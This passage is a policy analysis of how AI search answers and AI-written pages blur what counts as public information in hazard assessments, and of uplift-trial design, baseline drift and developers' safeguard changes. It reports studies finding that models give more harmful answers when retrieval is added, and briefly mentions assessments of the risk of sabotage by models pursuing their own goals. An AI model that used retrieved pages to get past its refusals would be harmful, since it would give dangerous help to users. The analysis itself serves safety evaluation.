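Rules that leave AI out of the baseline, such as SB 53's exemption for public information, rely on people being able to tell a public source from a model's output. AI search answers and AI-written pages make that harder.

### How a search service makes an AI answer

Google's AI Overviews appear above its ordinary search results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes how the company makes them, in roughly four steps:

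1. Someone enters a query, and Google's systems decide whether an AI answer would be useful.
2. Google's ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from its index of the web.
3. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, combines the material into an answer.
4. Google displays the answer with links to supporting pages.

AI Mode, a more conversational version, runs several related searches at once and brings the results together.

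The pages behind an AI search answer are public, and a patient person could read them without the model. But the model selects the relevant facts, orders them and explains them, which may be most of what a novice needs. The answer is therefore partly a public source and partly AI output. If a developer counts all of it as public information, it includes another model's explanation, but excluding all of it leaves out pages that people could have read anyway.

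The links help to separate the two parts, but not completely. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims in the answers against the cited pages. Of these claims, 11% lacked support. About 4% conflicted with the cited pages, and 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. A developer therefore can't assume that everything in an AI answer is on a public page. Almost 30% of the cited websites were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so someone using only those results might not have found them.

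AI Overviews appeared on 13.7% of these searches overall, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, an April 2026 study, found them on 51.5% of a set of queries collected from real users. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, people cannot turn them off, but after searching they can select a "Web" filter that shows only links. Those links can still include AI-written pages.

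### When Google withholds AI answers

Google says it has tried to keep AI Overviews from appearing on queries about "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics". AI Mode may also show links instead of an answer. Google's content policies prohibit its search features from showing content that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, but this rule does not apply to ordinary web results. One reason Google gives is that people might think a feature's content is better or more credible than a web result because of how Google presents it.

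Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a 2026 assessment of the risks to children, points out that Google's content policy does not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode. The policy's rule on harm probably covers AI Overviews anyway. Google's 2025 document applies some of its policies for search features to them, and its help page compares them to knowledge panels, which the content policy does cover.

If withholding AI answers works as intended, someone who searches for dangerous information gets a list of links, much as they would have in 2021. For these queries, Google may be closer to a pre-AI source than it is for everyday questions.

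Google does not publish its criteria for withholding AI answers, as Xu and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the withholding works. Common Sense Media ran 2,624 tests on children's accounts between May and July 2026. The testers found the responses to sensitive queries unpredictable. The AI features sometimes referred the user to a helpline, sometimes gave only links and sometimes gave no response. They also gave step-by-step instructions for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Google told the testers it had since made changes to address some of the prompts. The tests mostly covered mental health, schoolwork and bias, so they do not show how reliably Google withholds answers about weapons.

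Google can also remove answers. In January 2026 it withdrew some AI Overviews on liver-related searches after *The Guardian* reported that they contained inaccurate health information, according to Gizmodo. A developer that cites an AI answer as evidence that information is available needs to keep a dated copy, because the same search may return something else the next day.

### Whether search makes models more willing to help

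Several studies have found that models comply with more harmful requests when they can search. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused less often on all four of its test sets once they could retrieve material from Wikipedia or the web. In one test in *SafeSearch* (2025), the safest model gave harmful responses to 1.9% of requests without search and 11.2% with it.

These increases could come from the retrieved pages or from a change in the model's behaviour. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate the two in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear on Wikipedia. They asked each question without any documents, with documents that included the answer, and with documents on the same subject that did not. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer.

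| Model | No documents | Related documents without the answer | Documents including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Most of the increase came from models passing on what a page contained. In those cases the information was already public, and the model added convenience and perhaps a clearer explanation. Related documents that didn't contain the answer made three of the models less likely to answer correctly and the other two only slightly more likely.

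However, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that retrieval can increase harmful answers even when the retrieved page warns against the act, and that the harmful content then comes from the model. A link to a public page beside a dangerous answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer itself was public.

These experiments mostly used fairly small open-weight models without a search company's filters. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. The results are a reason to test AI search services on dangerous queries, but they do not show how often Google or its competitors would answer such queries.

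### How much of the web AI has written

Three studies have estimated how much web text comes from AI. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined newly published websites in the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the public web that includes both old and new pages. All three used versions of Pangram, a detector that looks for patterns typical of AI writing, and counted text that people had edited with AI as well as text written entirely by AI.

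| Study | Pages | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, in English | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 pages of any age, in English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages from that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |

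The estimates agree closely for new pages but not for the whole web. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for pages only in English, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found. Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that the detector misses, but that alone would raise the 10% figure only to about 14%. They also left out pages with very little text and set the detector's cut-off differently, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

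Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites, compared with almost 30% of pages on .com sites. They also found it on 12% of pages on the sites at the centre of the web's network of links, compared with 28% on the least connected sites. A developer therefore has better grounds for treating information as human work if it comes from a university's website than if it comes from an obscure commercial site.

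Detectors are more reliable for estimating totals than for judging a particular page. According to Visokay and colleagues, the free version of Pangram catches about 72% of fully AI-written English text and wrongly flags 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. If a developer used it on 1,000 English pages, 330 of which contained AI text, it would correctly flag about 238 of the 330, miss 92, and wrongly flag about 30 of the other 670. About one in eight of the pages it cleared would contain AI text, and about one in nine of the pages it flagged would be human-written.

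Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only whether a person or a model wrote the words. If a model rewrote a passage from a 2015 textbook, the page is AI output, but the information was public before modern AI. To decide whether the information counts as freely available, a developer needs to check whether an earlier source contained it in a similar form.

### How often AI answers cite AI-written pages

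Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited sources, and the AI-text detector Pangram classed about 16% of these as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The true figure is probably higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI text, it missed about 31%. Almost all the AI-written sources came from outside the 25 most cited websites, which included Wikipedia and several government sites.

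AI search may favour AI-written pages. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on measuring search and AI answers, describes a study by Kakimov and colleagues of Google searches on subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for each document's search ranking.

### How a model's output becomes a public source

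Suppose someone gets a model to write a hazardous passage that no earlier source contains in a similar form. If the model is hosted, its developer may have a record of the conversation. If the person ran an open-weight model on their own computer, any record is on that computer, where outsiders can't see it.

The person then posts the passage on a website without mentioning AI. Outsiders can see the page's address, its wording and perhaps a date. Only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues. A recent date shows that AI could have written the page, but not that it did. An AI detector may or may not recognise the style.

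Next, a search service finds the page and summarises it in the search model's own words, so running a detector on the summary doesn't show who wrote the original. The best remaining evidence is the link to the page, if the service provides one. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions, about 9%, cited no source.

Finally, another developer checks whether its model is allowed to provide the same information. Its staff find the page and the summary and conclude that the passage is publicly available, perhaps without realizing that they have counted a model's output as a public source. If their own model then repeats the passage and a user posts that answer too, the next developer will find two pages that seem to confirm each other.

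This can happen even if the first model's original passage contains mistakes that would cause anyone following its instructions to fail. A developer that considers the subject public might let a more capable model answer the same question correctly, which would release information that had never been available.

Experiments support part of this loop, though they did not involve hazardous information. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) used controlled experiments to study how AI-written pages can come to dominate search results and reduce the variety of sources. They warn that systems which answer from the web could quietly come to depend on AI-written evidence. Gizmodo reports that Google's spam rules now cover using AI to produce many pages "without adding value for users". That could slow the process for mass-produced text, but one person posting one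 passage would probably not break the rule.

### Hazardous information is a separate question

No published study measures how much of the hazardous information on the web was written by AI, or how often AI search answers draw on it. The studies above cover the web in general or everyday subjects such as health and politics, so applying their figures to weapons or cyberattacks would be a guess.

The AI-written share could be lower than average for hazardous information. Dolezal and colleagues think that people publish most AI text online to make money, and pages about obscure technical hazards earn little advertising revenue. Hosted models also refuse many requests for hazardous information. But the share could be higher if people use open-weight models to produce material that few human experts would publish.

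*RAG-Safety-Bench* gives limited evidence of what reference works contain. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles and ended up with 304 about explosives, 76 about chemical weapons and only 8 about biological weapons. This suggests that public availability varies greatly between fields, although the counts also depend on which articles they chose and which questions the model would write. They did not check whether people or AI had written the articles.

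Researchers could fill this gap by having experts collect pages on a hazardous subject, search archives for earlier versions of the same information, and publish only the totals. They would need to keep the collection secure, because a list of the most useful dangerous pages would itself be hazardous.

### Showing that a source does not depend on AI

Dated archives provide the strongest evidence. If an archive copied a page in 2020, the text in that copy existed by then, even if the website's owner has since changed the page. Visokay and colleagues treat pages archived before 2022 as almost free of AI text. To check this, they ran a commercial version of Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 20,100 such pages, and it flagged only two.

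Archives have gaps, especially for pages behind paywalls or logins, so a missing old copy does not prove that information is new. For a recent source, a developer could look for other evidence that its content does not come from a model, such as a named author's laboratory records or earlier drafts.

Labels and watermarks are less useful. A watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output, can show that a passage came from AI, but its absence doesn't show that a person wrote it. Dolezal and colleagues say text watermarks are easy to circumvent, and Tse and colleagues say developers of open-weight models cannot enforce labelling once people run the models themselves.

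Dolezal and colleagues would prefer to verify that a human wrote a document, using cryptographic records attached to it. Such records could show who signed the text and whether anyone has changed it since. They would not by themselves prove that the signer wrote it, because a person can sign text copied from a model.

A simpler approach is to rely on named reference works from before modern AI, such as particular editions of textbooks and dated versions of encyclopaedia articles. Staff can check these quickly, and another company's new model cannot alter them. But a fixed list leaves out many public sources. It can also make information look easier to get than it is, if only a few specialist libraries hold a listed book.

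All these methods work better if whoever claims that information is available has to prove it. The developer would name a specific source, show that it predates modern AI or is otherwise independent of it, and point to the passage that matches what its model would provide. Indira Saravanan and Fraser already do part of this by linking each of their questions to a Wikipedia article and the exact text that answers it. If the developer could not find such a source, it would treat the information as unavailable, so nobody would have to prove that a suspicious page came from AI.

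This burden of proof would sometimes lead a developer to withhold public information because nobody had found the right source. That much caution is reasonable for the few subjects where misuse could kill many people, but excessive for ordinary questions. The developer would have to research each hazardous subject in advance and let an outside auditor inspect the sources without publishing them.

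## What the comparison group in an uplift experiment may use

A company can name a baseline in its policy without measuring anything against it. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that attempts the same task without the model, and researchers usually do this in a randomised trial. Whatever they let the comparison group use is the baseline for that result, even if the company's policy names a different one.

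Many trials give the comparison group access to "the internet", but that description no longer makes clear whether the group had access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers drop the label "human uplift study" and instead state which AI system they tested, on what outcome, for which people and compared with what.

### The first trials

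In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* reported a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Some could use only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. OpenAI described the baseline as "existing resources (i.e., the internet)". It found at most a mild improvement with GPT-4, too small to be conclusive.

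RAND (2024) asked teams of researchers to play hostile groups planning a biological attack. All the teams could use the internet, and some, chosen at random, could also use a language model. Experts then scored the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions a 2023 experiment, apparently this one, that found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of teams.

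Both trials took place before Google added AI Overviews to its ordinary results, so an internet-only group was unlikely to get AI answers from a Google search.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures with Claude or with only the internet. The trial showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help.

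### A laboratory trial that blocked AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which is also the clearest about what its comparison group could use. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the making of a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions. The 77 people in the AI group could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous content switched off. The 76 people in the comparison group could use only the web.

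The comparison group could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all the AI tools the researchers knew of, including AI search answers. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers also blocked email and messaging. Everyone worked on laptops and phones supplied for the study, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 participants reported occasional help from AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

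Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the comparison group (6.6%). No single task showed a statistically significant difference either, although the AI group did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

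So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results make a very large effect unlikely, but they do not show that the models gave no help. The models tested are also more than a year old.

The trial measured models against the web of 2025 with AI tools removed. That is closer to California's exclusion of AI as a source than to OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021. The exclusion was incomplete because the firewalls blocked AI tools but not web pages written by AI. Those pages could have made the models look less helpful. The ban on contacting other people may have had the opposite effect, because a chatbot is more useful to someone who has nobody to ask. A novice in 2021 could have asked on a forum.

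### How AI use hides uplift

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that a comparison group can encounter AI output through search engines and AI-written pages. Participants can also use a chatbot after hours, and can often open the product under test on their own phones. The standard suggests that researchers restrict certain search engines or websites.

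The risk is greater when participants already know how to use AI well. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, describes a trial in which the comparison group could use only internet search. The tasks were computer-based biology work, some lasting up to 13 hours. Some people in both groups had experience evaluating models or writing prompts for them.

Suppose researchers forbid AI in the comparison group, but some participants secretly use an open-weight model. The invented novices from the first section show how this affects the result. They succeed 2% of the time without AI, 9% with today's open-weight models and 10% with a new hosted model.

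| Share of comparison group using AI | Comparison group's success | Success with the new model | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| A quarter | 3.75% | 10% | 6.25 points |
| Half | 5.5% | 10% | 4.5 points |
| Everyone | 9% | 10% | 1 point |

The new model is equally helpful in every row, but the measured uplift falls below the company's 5-point limit for strong safeguards once about 43% of the comparison group uses AI. If the baseline is meant to be pre-AI, their AI use always makes the new model look safer than it is.

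AI search answers can have the same effect even if everyone follows the rules. If they raised the comparison group's chance of success from 2% to 4%, the measured uplift would fall from 8 points to 6. A survey about chatbot use would not reveal this, because people may not think of a search as using AI.

A company that measures uplift against a current baseline wants the comparison group to have existing AI, so it should give everyone in that group a good open-weight model. If researchers forbid AI and half the group uses it anyway, the result will match neither the 8-point figure nor the 1-point figure, and nobody can interpret it without knowing how many people broke the rule.

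### What Anthropic's comparison groups could use

*Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. Anthropic had described the trial in Claude Opus 4's system card, the testing report released with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had "basic internet resources", and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards.

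The comparison group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the more capable Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the comparison group's score. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out needing stronger protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

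Anthropic wrote that it measures success against the tools available in 2023, but it did not define "basic internet resources" or say whether the comparison group could see AI search answers. If that group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have reached the limit of 2.8, so AI answers that added just 2.5 points could have hidden that Opus 4 had reached it. In any case, Anthropic gave both groups' scores as plus or minus 13 points, which made the trial too imprecise to show whether Opus 4 had reached the limit and was a good reason to apply the protections.

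In its 2025 article, Anthropic explained that it compares AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. By then, a free chatbot was about as easy to access as a search engine. This reasoning therefore supports a current baseline better than the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's policy.

The table compares what is known about this trial, the laboratory trial and two that Anthropic reported in 2026.

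| AI tested and task | People without the AI | People with it | What the comparison group had | AI search answers blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, written plan | 8–10 | 8–10 | "Basic internet resources" | Not stated |
| Mid-2025 models, laboratory work | 76 | 77 | The web, without contact with other people | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, written virology protocol | 6 | 12 | Internet only | Not stated |
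| Claude Mythos 5, chemical weapons scenarios | 3 | 7 | Internet only | Not stated |

### When people estimate what they could do without AI

Anthropic has also begun to rely on estimates of how people would have done without AI. In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, used Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams took 16 hours. No team attempted the work without AI tools, but expert graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days.

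Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and published the results in September. Seven of the nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. No internet-only group appears in the account of that model's human-run chemical and biological tests.

The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust these judgements, even though they come from people who know the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it was helping. At least one group was probably misjudging what AI could do for a novice.

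The participants' answers also suggest that comparison groups without AI may become hard to recruit. A biologist who thinks a task is impossible without AI has little reason to spend 16 hours trying it that way. People who still volunteer may be unusually good at working without AI, which would make a new model's help look smaller than it is for everyone else.

### Three groups instead of two

A trial can measure both baselines if one group has no AI, another has existing AI and a third has the new model. In the invented example of the novices, such a trial could produce both the 8-point and the 1-point figures.

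Anthropic came close to this design when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Biologists with PhDs each wrote a protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. No participant produced a complete protocol.

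Groups this small give uncertain results. In an earlier round, ten people with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group with its successor, although they had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work. The group with existing AI used one of Anthropic's own hosted models, so the trial does not show how much Mythos Preview added beyond the open-weight models that anyone could download.

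A three-group trial also needs far more people if the new model adds little. By a standard calculation, it needs about 135 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 10% success, but about 13,500 per group for the difference between 9% and 10%. No developer is likely to run a trial that large. A claim that a new model adds only one percentage point to what open-weight models provide will therefore need other evidence, such as the benchmark comparisons that OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

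Even with only two groups, an experiment needs many participants if success is rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests starting with at least 100 people in the AI group to detect successful uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. Even then, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 would succeed. Researchers can use fewer people if they score partial progress, as Anthropic did by counting critical failures in written plans, but a better plan is only indirect evidence that someone could carry it out.

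### Estimating risk without AI from past data

Researchers can also estimate the baseline without a comparison group. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed such a method at SaferAI and tried it on cyberattacks. They start with the risk from attackers who make "negligible or no use of AI" and then estimate how AI changes it. The calculation multiplies four quantities:

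expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50,000 in damage. The baseline damage is $5 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 12 per attacker and the success rate to 1.5%, the damage rises to $9 million. An uplift trial would normally measure the change in the success rate but not the extra attempts.

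Where historical data are scarce, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range, using a structured process of estimation and discussion. Many simulations then draw values from those ranges to produce a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. The researchers also explore using language models as estimators, because few people are expert in both AI and the risk in question.

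This method avoids the problem of participants secretly using AI, but AI can also affect the historical data. Murray and colleagues write that AI is already increasing the risk of cyberattacks, so recent records include some of its effects. Analysts can use older records, but they then have to adjust for other changes since, such as better defences or more valuable targets.

Numerical predictions have the advantage that later events can show them to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't change, researchers know to review the model. This check works best for common crimes such as fraud. Biological attacks are so rare that past records can only put an upper limit on the baseline, and the rest of the estimate depends on expert judgement.

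## Whether the standard must keep falling

When companies measure new models against whatever people can already get, each release with weaker safeguards makes the next one look safer and gives other developers less reason to withhold similar help. This process is called baseline drift. Critics fear that it will lower every company's standards to those of the least careful one.

### How far a small limit can stretch

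Let B be the help already available, expressed as a novice's chance of completing some harmful task, and let d be the largest increase that a company's rule allows. Under a current baseline, a new model may raise the chance to B + d. Once people can get that model, B + d becomes the new B, and the next company may add d again. After n releases the chance can reach:

B + n × d

Under a fixed baseline, every developer measures from the original B. If they all keep the rule, the chance stays at or below B + d, however many models they release.

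Suppose B is 2%, d is 2 percentage points, and ten developers publish the weights of a model one after another.

| Releases so far | Highest chance allowed, current baseline | Highest chance allowed, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 22% | 4% |

After ten releases, the current baseline has allowed 200 more successes per 1,000 novices, and the fixed baseline 20.

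The earlier example of five releases that each added 4 points also ended at 22%. Halving the limit therefore achieves nothing if developers release twice as many models, and a company can split one large increase into several small ones. If ten companies each add 1 point a month, the total rises by 10 a month, although each company may think it is moving slowly.

The formula gives an upper limit on the drift, and the actual drift may be smaller. A model that is no more helpful than existing ones adds nothing, and a hosted model adds little while its safeguards hold. But companies could also exceed the upper limit by mistake, because the further the drift has gone, the harder it is to check that the next model stays within its own limit. By the same standard calculation as for the uplift trials, detecting an increase from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 people per group, while detecting one from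 20% to 22% takes about 6,500.

The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because someone could do better than 4% by combining two models that each stay within the limit.

### What nobody can undo and what companies can choose

People sometimes call baseline drift a ratchet, meaning that it can move only one way. That is true of what exists in the world, because nobody can recall published weights.

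A policy's standard for what counts as freely available does not have to keep falling, because the company decides whether its baseline includes other developers' models and can change that decision. California's SB 53 leaves those models out of its exemption for public information, so a new open-weight model gives people more help without widening the exemption.

Total risk can fall even though part of the ratchet is permanent. Tse and colleagues judge a release partly by "societal resilience", a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, so the same model can fall above or below their threshold depending on how well prepared people are when it comes out. Stricter screening of DNA orders or faster software fixes can reduce the damage from a model that nobody can withdraw.

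### Three steps from a release to weaker safeguards

For one developer's release to weaken another's safeguards, three things have to happen:

1. A developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards.
2. Other developers count that model as part of what people already have.
3. Those developers relax their own safeguards, or decide not to build stronger ones.

An open-weight developer controls only the first step. It could delay the release, keep hazardous material out of the training data or offer the model only as a hosted service. A government with authority over the developer could require any of these. Other companies control the second step, which they can prevent by using a fixed baseline.

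The third step doesn't follow automatically from the second. A company can acknowledge that its safeguards now prevent less harm and still keep them, because their remaining benefit may outweigh their drawbacks when a successful attack could kill thousands of people. It may also have commercial reasons to keep them. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can earn a "trust premium" with customers, business partners and recruits, and that weakening safeguards could provoke a public backlash.

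Standards could also fall before anyone has released a dangerous model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether a company's risk estimates should include models it expects competitors to release. If companies did include them, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

Hosted models may help create the alternatives that their developers later cite. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.AI had built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The researchers named GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the likely sources. Z.AI did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If they are right, the developer of either model could cite GLM-5.2 as a reason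 to relax its standard, even though GLM-5.2 gained some of its abilities from that developer's own model.

### Sudden collapse and slow accumulation

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In a "boiling frog" scenario, many companies make small concessions that each look reasonable, and nobody notices how much they add up to.

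Journalists, legislators and customers would easily notice a sudden collapse and could identify the company that started it and the ones that followed, although they might have little time to act. If the standard fell gradually, they would have more time but no obvious moment to act. Williams and colleagues expect a weaker immediate backlash if risk rises gradually, unless the trend contributes to a visible incident.

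In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare this with practice in mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge systems against a stable baseline and preset limits. They warn that AI developers' shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry, while favourable comparisons create a false sense of safety. They list tracking accumulated risk as an open problem, but class it as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus, which implies that companies could start keeping a running total now.

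Expert advice has moved in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks, recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. Tse and colleagues cite the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for the warning that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a substantial total even when each looks acceptable. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns a single release and the second concerns the total across releases.

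Adding up the companies' own figures can understate the total risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, such as people permanently losing control of an AI system. The chance that at least one causes it is 87.5%, and it would be 75% if any one of them stopped. Each can therefore truthfully report a marginal contribution of 12.5 percentage points. These sum to 37.5 points, less than half the real risk. If the developers use similar technology and would fail for the same reasons, their reported contributions would be even smaller.

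Critics of marginal-risk reasoning conclude that it discourages the obvious remedy, an agreement by all three to stop. Some defenders reply that developers rarely justify building advanced AI by their small share of the risk, and instead argue that their participation improves the odds of a good outcome. That may be a better argument, but it is about benefits, so showing that the marginal risk is low is not enough to establish it.

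### What developers have done since 2025

No developer appears to have publicly used an exception that lets it relax safeguards because of a competitor. This is weaker evidence of stable safeguards than it seems, because some policies let staff take rivals' models into account without announcing an exception. Still, a sudden collapse in safeguards would probably have become public, and none has.

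Williams and colleagues report that in September 2025 Google dropped its caveat that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on other companies, but kept its exception for security against theft.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company strengthening safeguards while open-weight rivals existed. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, as a precaution. Besides filters and access controls, Anthropic had planned slower monitoring to catch threats the filters missed and a rapid response when someone got around the other protections.

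Capable open-weight models were already available, and Anthropic's policy then contained a broad competitor exception. Anthropic kept its protections after OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its July 2026 policy extends protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses that could help create novel weapons.

Anthropic also narrowed one requirement in May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections. Its security standard had been meant to stop all thieves except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The revised version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not attribute it to competition, so it is evidence of a weaker standard but not of baseline drift.

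In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing competition as one reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

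Anthropic removed one requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it. On February 10, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, and GovAI notes that the policy no longer committed Anthropic to providing such an explanation. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

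Developers of hosted models have added restrictions for cybersecurity. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws. They did this even though Axios had reported in June that two security companies found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models on tests of investigating attacks and finding flaws. If companies loosened restrictions as soon as a comparable open-weight model appeared, one would expect to see it first in cybersecurity.

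The record so far is short, and it fits a slow weakening of promises better than a collapse of safeguards. Companies have mostly kept or strengthened the protections they had already built, but Anthropic weakened its commitment to build stronger ones for future models regardless of what competitors did.

Stronger safeguards can still leave more risk than before if capabilities grow faster. Suppose 10% of novices using a model would succeed without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 90% of those successes. That leaves 10 successes per 1,000 novices. If 40% would succeed with a later model without safeguards, and its better safeguards prevent 95% of those successes, 20 remain. An outsider who compared only the safeguards would see an improvement. Checking whether the standard has held requires an estimate of the remaining risk, and the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own assessments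 of it.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 tests whether an open-weight developer will hold back voluntarily. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's cyber abilities developed faster than expected as Z.AI scaled up the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but more than doubles that model's scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Axios reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of the hosted models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

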